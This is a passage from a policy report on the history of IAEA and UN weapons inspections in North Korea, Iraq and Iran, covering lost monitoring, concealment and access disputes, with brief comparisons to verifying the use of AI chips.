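The inspectors also needed outside help. They had visited one of the suspected waste sites without noticing anything wrong, and only the older photographs revealed that the building had a lower story. In the case against North Korea, laboratory samples showed that its declaration was false, and satellite images indicated where the missing evidence might be.

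Nuclear material is unusually helpful to inspectors because it carries a physical record of its history. An AI chip has no comparable record of the calculations it has performed, so laboratory tests could not show whether its owner had used it to train a forbidden model.

### Losing the record

In 1993, North Korea still let IAEA inspectors in, but mainly to maintain their equipment. In August, after visa delays, a team came to carry out a full set of inspections, but North Korea let it do only part of the work, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). Cameras and seals need regular attention, and the IAEA warned that its earlier data could lose value if inspectors could not do the rest of their job.

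A much larger loss came in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the small reactor. North Korea claimed that almost all the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions and measure their irradiation. If the rods were original, the measurements should have matched the reactor's declared history. If operators had replaced many of them, the fuel they removed could have been the source of undeclared plutonium.

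North Korea allowed inspectors to watch the unloading but not to select rods. It offered to let them take samples later from the storage pond, but much of the evidence depended on knowing where each rod had been in the reactor, which no later inspection could establish. Using a new machine around the clock, operators removed the fuel much faster than the IAEA had expected. On 2 June the agency declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

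The IAEA's Board then suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid to North Korea. North Korea left the agency in response, but the NPT still required it to accept inspections.

### The freeze and the expulsions

Under the Agreed Framework, reached with the United States later in 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for a promise of two modern power reactors and better relations. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country continuously from 1994 until the end of 2002 to monitor the freeze.

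The inspectors could verify that the frozen plants stayed idle, but they still could not check the 1992 declaration. They also did not detect the secret uranium enrichment program that North Korea began in the late 1990s. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and can produce material for a bomb that needs no plutonium. Constant access to known sites therefore did not guarantee that inspectors would find a program elsewhere. By then the IAEA had drafted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but North Korea never adopted it.

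In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to the enrichment program. The freeze collapsed in December, and the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) recorded how quickly the monitoring ended:

| Date in December 2002 | What North Korea did |
|---|---|
| 12 | Asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 | Cut most seals at the small reactor and disabled surveillance equipment |
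| 22 | Cut all seals and disabled all cameras at the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods |
| 23–24 | Cut seals at the fuel plant, then removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant |
| 27 | Told the IAEA that its inspectors should leave |

The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. North Korea argued that they had been there only to monitor the freeze, a bargain with Washington. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement still required their presence. Because the agency had inspectors on site, it learned almost immediately which seals were broken and which material was at risk, but it could not stop North Korea from processing that material.

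In January 2003 North Korea announced its immediate withdrawal from the NPT. It argued that 89 days of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993. Mutalov says almost no one accepted this reasoning. The Security Council still imposed no sanctions until 2006.

Inspectors returned in July 2007, after talks among six countries produced an agreement to shut down Yongbyon. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. In 2012 it said it would let IAEA inspectors return to monitor a pause in enrichment at Yongbyon, but the deal behind that offer soon collapsed.

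### Satellite images and official photographs

Since 2009 the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images and open sources such as North Korean state media. Its analysts can see new buildings, vehicles and, at a reactor, signs that the cooling system is running. Enrichment is harder to monitor because it takes place in closed halls and needs no large reactor or cooling tower.

In a report of 28 August 2026, the agency identified a new two-story building at Yongbyon as the site's second enrichment plant. Analysts matched satellite images with photographs that state media had released after the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited in June. The photographs showed that both floors held cascades, groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reported that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson,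 near Pyongyang, had begun enriching uranium in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi gave the Board a further update on 18 November. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), North Korea had been extending its older enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September and had completed the exterior by late October.

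These findings are good evidence that North Korea is adding enrichment capacity, but they give little indication of how much enriched uranium it has. The building has room for 28 cascades, but production also depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges in each cascade, how long they run and how far they enrich the uranium. Grossi refers to weapons-grade material, but the IAEA has never taken a sample inside any of these plants.

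The agency also depends on what North Korea chooses to publish. Without the photographs from Kim's visit, analysts would have had much less reason to connect that building with centrifuges. A government may release such pictures to advertise its nuclear strength, but not if it wants to hide the plant.

The IAEA's advantage is in interpreting satellite images. Its staff can compare new images with what earlier inspectors saw inside Yongbyon and with enrichment plants that they inspect elsewhere. The agency has no special advantage in seeing buildings from space. NK Pro, a subscription service run by NK News, reported the extension in September, about two months before Grossi described it to the Board (Zwirko 2026, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

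### Two bodies in one country

Neither the IAEA nor the sanctions panel could enter North Korea in the 2010s and early 2020s, and both worked with satellite images and material from governments. The panel could also follow ships, banks and smuggled goods abroad, which are mostly beyond the IAEA's remit. But on 26 August 2024, less than four months after the panel closed, the IAEA issued its regular report, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), without needing a new mandate from the Security Council.

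The IAEA has also kept its records and expertise. In 2011 it published a history of suspected undeclared nuclear activity in North Korea and its own efforts to investigate that activity. As Albright and Brannan (2011) explain in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, the agency included new information about the origin of cylinders of uranium gas in Libya, which had bought centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. A body that inspects many countries can use evidence from one to investigate another. Since 2017 the agency has had a North Korea team, which follows the program and prepares for the possible return of inspectors.

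The IAEA's funding is less secure. The United States and China together owe about 45 percent of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Grossi warned in June 2026 that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

If North Korea readmitted inspectors, they would have maps, old measurements and a list of unanswered questions. They would have to measure the remaining plutonium and uranium from scratch, with no unbroken record to check the results against. They could not measure what North Korea used in its six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so even full access might not settle how much it had produced.

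## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2007

North Korea kept IAEA inspectors out of two suspected waste sites by refusing permission. The Security Council tried to prevent such refusals in Iraq by creating, after the 1991 Gulf War, a temporary inspection body with the right to enter any site in the country without warning. The inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of weapons. In early 2003 their successors correctly reported no sign that Iraq had restarted its programs, but the United States and its allies invaded that March.

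### Resolution 687 and UNSCOM

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the terms for a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, the factories that made them, and anything it could use to build nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections and formed a special Iraq team. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered everything else and could pick undeclared sites for both bodies to inspect.

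The resolution also gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. The UN had banned Iraq's oil exports since the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and the ban would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But any permanent member could use its veto to keep the ban in place.

An exchange of letters in May 1991 set out the inspectors' rights to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview people, take photographs from the ground or the air, and send samples abroad for analysis, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. The United States lent the inspectors a U-2 spy plane.

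Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991, Iraqis fired shots to stop IAEA inspectors from photographing trucks carrying material from the nuclear weapons program. In September, Iraq detained another nuclear team in a parking lot for four days after the inspectors refused to hand back documents they had found. It also kept out UNSCOM's helicopters for three months that year.

Most UN inspections in Iraq between April and early October 1997 went ahead unhindered. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, records more than 170 site inspections by visiting teams and more than 700 by teams based in Iraq in those months. Iraq did block visits to three sites within five days near the end of that period.

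The resident teams ran a long-term monitoring system, which Iraq had accepted in late 1993. They visited factories that could make either civilian goods or weapons, and they watched some of them with cameras around the clock. From 1996 they also tracked imports of dual-use equipment from the border to the factory floor. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the inspectors' review of their own work, calls the import checks an enormous benefit but describes problems with the cameras. Dust and sunlight obscured the view of some, and Iraq often stopped using a machine once a camera was pointed at it.

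### How inspectors uncovered hidden programs

Iraq made false declarations even though inspectors had strong rights of entry. In 1991 it handed over many of its older chemical weapons but secretly kept two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq later said it had destroyed these weapons in secret that summer. The resolution required international supervision of any destruction, and Iraq had deliberately obscured what it destroyed.

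Inspectors used several kinds of evidence to investigate Iraq's work on VX, a nerve agent. Iraq said in 1991 that it had done only laboratory research on VX. Purchase records then showed that it had bought large quantities of the ingredients, and foreign suppliers helped to confirm this. Inspectors also found some documents, questioned Iraqi scientists and debriefed defectors. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. Inspectors found chemical traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, once they knew which plant had made it.

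The biggest breakthrough came in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to a large cache of documents at Kamel's chicken farm. Iraq admitted hiding weapons and records and disclosed much more about its biological program. UNSCOM had already reported suspicions about that program in December 1994, so the discovery did not depend on the defection alone.

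But the documents also showed that Iraq had badly misled the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favorable conclusions it had already given the Council, according to its last major report (circulated by Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999*). After that, inspectors spent less time checking declarations and more time looking for evidence of concealment.

### Weapons destroyed and weapons missing

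By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals (UNSCOM 1998). It had also destroyed Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. UNSCOM and the IAEA together demolished 16 buildings connected with nuclear weapons work, according to the Commonwealth Institute.

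The remaining dispute was largely about bookkeeping. UNSCOM tried to calculate how many weapons Iraq might still have:

Weapons unaccounted for = made or imported − used in war − verifiably destroyed

Inspectors relied on Iraq for many of their numbers, and an error in one could make Iraq appear to have a large stockpile. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, up to 6,000 more bombs could have remained in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it.

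Iraq also said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the gas would have decayed anyway. When inspectors tested mustard from a dozen other shells in April 1998, it was still 94 to 97 percent pure. These discrepancies were good reasons to keep asking questions, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had the weapons, because secret destruction and poor records could also have left them unaccounted for.

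### Borrowed staff and American intelligence

UNSCOM depended on a few governments. In 1998 its headquarters had just over 60 staff, of whom more than 40 were specialists supplied by member states. For its first five years it relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets. In October 1996 it warned that it would have to start closing down in January unless it received a share of Iraq's oil revenue. By then Iraq had accepted a plan for limited oil sales under UN control, and 0.8 percent of the proceeds went to the inspectors.

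Borrowing experts from governments let UNSCOM begin inspecting within about two months of the resolution, and governments initially sent some of their best people. But UNSCOM could not easily prove that these experts answered only to the UN. Iraq complained that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence for Iraq's enemies.

Iraq's complaint about spying was at least partly true. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The devices intercepted Iraqi military communications, reportedly without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had separately eavesdropped on Iraqi communications, with help from friendly governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. That operation served the inspectors' mandate, but Iraq had little reason to trust the distinction. A government asked to put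 foreign monitoring equipment in its data centers would also worry that the equipment could be used for spying.

Intelligence also influenced the inspectors. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, argues in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Western agencies "lost [their] objectivity" because their governments wanted to topple Saddam Hussein, and that the agencies kept giving UNSCOM stories of Iraqi violations.

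By 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM distrusted each other, and the Security Council was divided. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq had concluded that sanctions would continue however much it cooperated. Iraq stopped cooperating on 31 October. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, withdrew the inspectors on 16 December. The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq within hours, and UNSCOM never returned.

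### What UNMOVIC changed

Early in 1999 the Council asked a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim what to do next. According to the Arms Control Association, the panel found that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programs but that important questions remained, and it warned that the risk would grow while inspectors stayed out. In December the Council voted to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea. China, France and Russia abstained.

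| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid most of them | The UN employed nearly all of them, drawing on a roster from more than 50 countries |
| Money | Donations and frozen assets, then a share of oil revenue | A share of oil revenue from the start |
| Training | A few days before a mission, or none | Several weeks |
| Satellite images | Governments supplied almost all | UNMOVIC also bought its own |
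| Laboratory tests | Sometimes a single national laboratory | At least two laboratories, with part of each sample for Iraq where possible |

UNMOVIC also accepted intelligence from governments through a single office and gave none in return. It acknowledged in its own review that this may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew. Another drawback of independence was that UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. In July 2000 the Washington Institute, an American research group, reported that some Council members were pressing Blix to leave out experienced arms control specialists to placate Iraq.

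Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. In that time it returned to prohibited missile work, which UNMOVIC cites as evidence that inspections had deterred such work. The inspectors were judging their own profession, but Kamel and other senior Iraqis had told them that the inspections were a deterrent.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

American troops were gathering in the Gulf when the Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, giving Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Inspectors resumed work on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration that largely repeated earlier ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*.

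UNMOVIC's teams had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time they left in mid-March, including 88 sites that inspectors had never visited. They went to palaces, military bases, private homes and farms, and followed up tips about mobile laboratories and underground facilities. They found nothing significant with ground-penetrating radar.

UNMOVIC inspectors found some violations in 2002 and 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. UNMOVIC also determined that Iraq's new Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometer range limit. Iraq had destroyed about two-thirds of these missiles under supervision by the time the inspectors left.

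On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. UNMOVIC likewise reported no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its other programs, or that it still had significant quantities of banned items from before 1991. But UNMOVIC did not certify that Iraq was disarmed. On 19 March, less than a day before the invasion began, it gave the Council a list of important questions that Iraq still had to answer.

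### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion the United States sent its own search teams, the largest of which was the Iraq Survey Group. They had far more people, money and equipment than the UN inspectors (Poitevin 2007). They could also question Iraqi scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. In its final report, in October 2004, the group said it had found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and no evidence that Iraq had revived its programs to make them.

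UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that this matched his inspectors' conclusions, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation concerning Iraq* (2007). The Americans did learn some new details, such as the location of an undeclared site in Baghdad where Iraqi scientists said they had dumped liquid anthrax in 1991. In March 2005 a US government commission called the prewar judgments of American intelligence "dead wrong".

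### Why accurate inspections did not prevent the war

The inspectors could report only that they had not found weapons. They would have needed a complete account of what Iraq had made and what had happened to it to prove that none existed, and Iraq had made that impossible by secretly destroying weapons in 1991. The Council's resolutions required Iraq to provide the proof, so governments that already believed it was hiding weapons could treat every gap in the records as evidence that it was. UNMOVIC concluded that requiring a country to prove a negative leads to endless inspections.

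Iraq's history also made the findings less convincing. UNSCOM had reported progress before 1995 and then discovered that Iraq had deceived it. In 2003, supporters of the war could argue that another clean result meant only that Iraq had become better at hiding things. More time would have helped answer that argument, and UNMOVIC believed it could have settled many of the open questions. But the military buildup that had helped get inspectors into Iraq also left them less than four months to work.

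Even if the inspectors had been certain that Iraq had no banned weapons, they might not have prevented the invasion. They reported to the Security Council, which could refuse to authorize a war but could not stop a permanent member from starting one. The United States and Britain sought a further resolution in March 2003, dropped it when they could not win enough support, and invaded without it. The inspections may have made it easier for other governments to withhold support, but the United States and Britain relied on their own intelligence.

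### Closing UNMOVIC

The occupying powers did not let UNMOVIC back into Iraq. It lasted another four years because its mandate had no expiry date and the Council could not agree on how to end it. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to cite the Iraq Survey Group's findings. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the evidence behind those findings and wanted a final report from UNMOVIC instead, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Meanwhile, UNMOVIC studied satellite images, trained inspectors and wrote quarterly reports.

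On 29 June 2007 the Council voted 14 to none to end the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq team. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records that Russia abstained, complaining that UNMOVIC had never officially certified that the case was closed. Perricos told the Council that it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty". Some of that uncertainty had arisen since March 2003, when inspectors knew the location of more than 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment. By 2007 they could trace only a few. Someone had also broken into bunkers of old chemical weapons that Iraq had sealed in 1994 while UNSCOM watched.

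UNMOVIC left a public history of more than a thousand pages, with sensitive technical information removed. The Security Council asked the Secretary-General to keep the confidential parts of its archive under strict control. The Council did not arrange to maintain the roster of 380 trained experts and only encouraged governments to preserve similar skills. Some of the knowledge survived through individuals such as Sellström, who had learned the work on the job at UNSCOM and led the UN's investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in 2013.

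## The IAEA in Iran: inspection rights without entry

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after Iraq lost a war, but Iran accepted them by agreement. Iran took on increasingly broad obligations between 1974 and 2015, then dropped most of the later ones in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear plants. No IAEA inspector has entered those plants since, although the agency still has the legal right to inspect them.

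### What the Additional Protocol adds

Iran's safeguards agreement came into force in May 1974 and follows the same model text as North Korea's. On routine inspections, inspectors may read the accounting records but may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, such as the places where operators measure material. They normally give a day's notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others. These routine rights do not cover a workshop or laboratory that the state never declared.

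The IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close that gap. A state that accepts it must declare far more than its nuclear material. The state must map each nuclear site and describe every building on it. It must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, its exports of such equipment, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Most of this is due within 180 days, with updates every May.

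Inspectors can then visit places on or off the declared sites to check that the state's declaration is complete. They give at least 24 hours' written notice with their reasons. If they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, they can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They can also name any location in the country and ask to take environmental samples, usually by wiping dust from walls and equipment. Particles of enriched uranium too small to see can reveal what people once did in a room. If the state can't give access to that location, it must make every reasonable effort to help the inspectors at a nearby location or in some other way.

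In North Korea in 1993, the IAEA had to justify a special inspection, consult the government and then go to its Board. The Additional Protocol turned some of that exceptional access into a standing right. Inspectors may not use this right to check everything systematically, and the state normally gets a chance to explain a discrepancy first. The state can also ask for managed access, for example to protect commercial secrets. But under the model text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, such arrangements may not stop inspectors from taking the steps needed to rule out undeclared material.

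Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006 without ratifying it. In 2003 it also accepted a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, the state could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

### What the 2015 deal added on top

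In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions. The deal capped enrichment for 15 years at 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors. Iran also resumed applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol.

The deal also let inspectors visit the main enrichment site at Natanz daily, measure enrichment with instruments attached to the pipes, and follow uranium ore concentrate from the mines onward. They monitored the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges, which ordinary safeguards barely cover because the workshops need not contain any uranium. But a government that wants a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges for it, and if inspectors have counted every rotor that the known workshops produce, it also needs a secret workshop to make them.

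The IAEA estimated in 2025 that implementing the Additional Protocol and monitoring the nuclear deal in Iran cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

### How Iran withdrew the access

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it cut back the monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras the IAEA had installed under the deal.

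| Source of access | What it gave inspectors | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 deal | Access to centrifuge workshops, ore concentrate and daily visits to Natanz | Iran cut access in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022 |
| Additional Protocol | Wider declarations, short-notice visits and sampling at undeclared places | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Early design information for new plants | Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021 |
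| 1974 safeguards agreement | Regular checks of declared material and plants | Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 |

Iran first dropped the commitments that were easiest to leave. The 2015 deal was a political bargain that one party had already abandoned, and Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol. By contrast, the IAEA argues that Iran had no right to drop Modified Code 3.1 on its own, because Article 39 of the safeguards agreement allows changes to such arrangements only with the agency's consent. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran is the only country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that doesn't apply the rule.

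### Continuity of knowledge

The model safeguards agreement limits the intensity of inspections at larger plants to what is "necessary and sufficient" to maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that inspectors keep through seals, cameras and visits.

Suppose a storeroom holds a steel cylinder containing 20 kilograms of enriched uranium. An inspector weighs the cylinder, measures the enrichment, fastens a numbered seal to the valve and leaves a camera running. A month later another inspector checks the seal for tampering, reviews the recording and measures a few cylinders chosen at random. If everything agrees, last month's measurement is still valid and nobody has to open the cylinder. The safeguards also back each other up. If the camera fails for a night, the seal can still show that nobody opened the valve.

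If the seals, the camera and the visits all stop for a year and a half, a returning inspector can still weigh every cylinder the government presents. But if some are missing, no instrument can show whether bombs destroyed them or somebody took them away. Even if every cylinder is there, the government may have enriched more uranium in the meantime without recording it.

Inspectors can fill some of the gaps in the record by comparing the natural uranium that went into the plants with the product and waste that came out, sampling the equipment and studying the operators' logs. But the state wrote those logs, and bombing scatters the material and damages the equipment that inspectors would need to examine.

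The gap is harder to close for centrifuges, because measuring one doesn't reveal how many others the same workshop made. The IAEA lost access to Iran's workshops more than four years before the bombing and cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has now. AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium in this respect. They are manufactured goods that owners can move, and counting the chips in one building doesn't reveal how many are in another.

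### Ten weapons' worth of uranium

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent uranium-235 in April 2021. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, but most of the work of enriching uranium to that level is done by the time it reaches 60 percent. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced a stock at this level.

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The agency's yardstick for one weapon, the significant quantity, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. If all of the stock was at 60 percent, the sum is:

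440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

This agrees with Grossi's warning, in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs. Enriching the stock to 90 percent would leave some uranium-235 in the waste. If that waste were 20 percent uranium-235, Iran would get about 252 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent, which could add about one and a half significant quantities. None of these figures shows that Iran had decided to build a weapon or could turn the material into one quickly.

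Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the bombing, and the rest was an estimate from operating records. They have verified none of the uranium since. The IAEA aims to check uranium of this kind every month, to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth within that time. By mid-November 2026, the uranium had gone seventeen months without a check.

### The Board's finding and the first attack

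The IAEA had been asking Iran since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Inspectors found some of the traces on visits under the Additional Protocol, while Iran still applied it. On 31 May 2025 Grossi gave the Board a comprehensive assessment of the case. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described the assessment as clear evidence that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and noted that it linked some of the undeclared activities to Iran's work before 2003.

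On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate over these sites amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. According to a policy brief by FDD (2026), an American think tank that favors strong pressure on Iran, the resolution accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", meaning cleaning them up before inspectors could examine them.

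On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the agency called off the visit. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later.

The loss of access began when the IAEA itself halted field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to a September 2025 agency report (IAEA, 2025). The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. Iran's parliament also voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law a week later. Grossi responded that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

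### The Cairo arrangement

Inspectors returned to the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr at the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming the other inspections. Iran would report on the bombed plants and the nuclear material in them, a step toward inspections there. The two sides would hold technical talks to settle how to inspect each plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi stressed that these steps changed none of the rights or duties in the safeguards agreement.

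The Cairo arrangement was already at risk when it was signed, because Britain, France and Germany had triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August. By their account, the sanctions took effect a month later. Iran said it would stay in the NPT but suspend the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran still allowed ten inspections at seven undamaged facilities in October and November, but none at the bombed sites.

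On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The day before, Russia had argued in the *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that Grossi's latest report gave the Board no reason to act. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, and Iran formally ended the Cairo arrangement the same day. The resolution may have been more a pretext than a reason for ending it, since the IAEA had reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to implement the arrangement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

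By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into twelve of its thirteen undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. The undamaged facilities were the ones that mattered least, however. Inspectors could say that a research reactor in Tehran was not being used to separate plutonium, but they had no information about the uranium that worried most governments.

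In early February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency could not tell from the images whether the drivers were clearing debris, reinforcing the entrance or taking material away, and it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack and that it considered normal safeguards untenable, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

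### War, a memorandum and a referral

Grossi advised American and Iranian negotiators at indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and officials planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months. Satellite images showed damage to the entrances of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor.

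Inspectors next worked in Iran on 1–3 June, at Bushehr. A week later the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for refusing access to the bombed plants and not accounting for the material in them.

That month the United States and Iran also signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. Johnson's UN News article *US-Iran deal* reported that it allowed up to 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on enrichment and other issues, with sanctions relief among the terms. Grossi welcomed its recognition of the IAEA's "indispensable role" and said that technical work could now begin. Asked about inspections a little later, he insisted, "This is going to happen", according to Bloomberg's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026).

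Inspectors did not return to the bombed plants that summer. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran allowed no field inspections anywhere in the period covered by Grossi's next report. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) said that Russian and Chinese opposition made action by the Council unlikely. Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October and called access "Iran's legal obligation", but the referral looked largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

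When the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on 13 November, it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, though inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September. Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. If Iran had applied modified Code 3.1, it would have had to send the agency design information when it decided to build the plant. Instead it announced the plant a day before the bombing, and the agency never inspected it.

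### Stonewalling or self-defense

When the Board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They argued that inspectors had long been ready to return and that, as Grossi had repeatedly said, no technical obstacle currently kept them out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect and punished the victim, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

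Some of Iran's claims are stronger than others. Najafi told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". That may have been true in some damaged halls, but it doesn't explain why Iran has sent no report on its uranium. Article 68 of the safeguards agreement requires a prompt report after such damage or loss, and Iranian officials could write at least a provisional one without letting inspectors into the tunnels.

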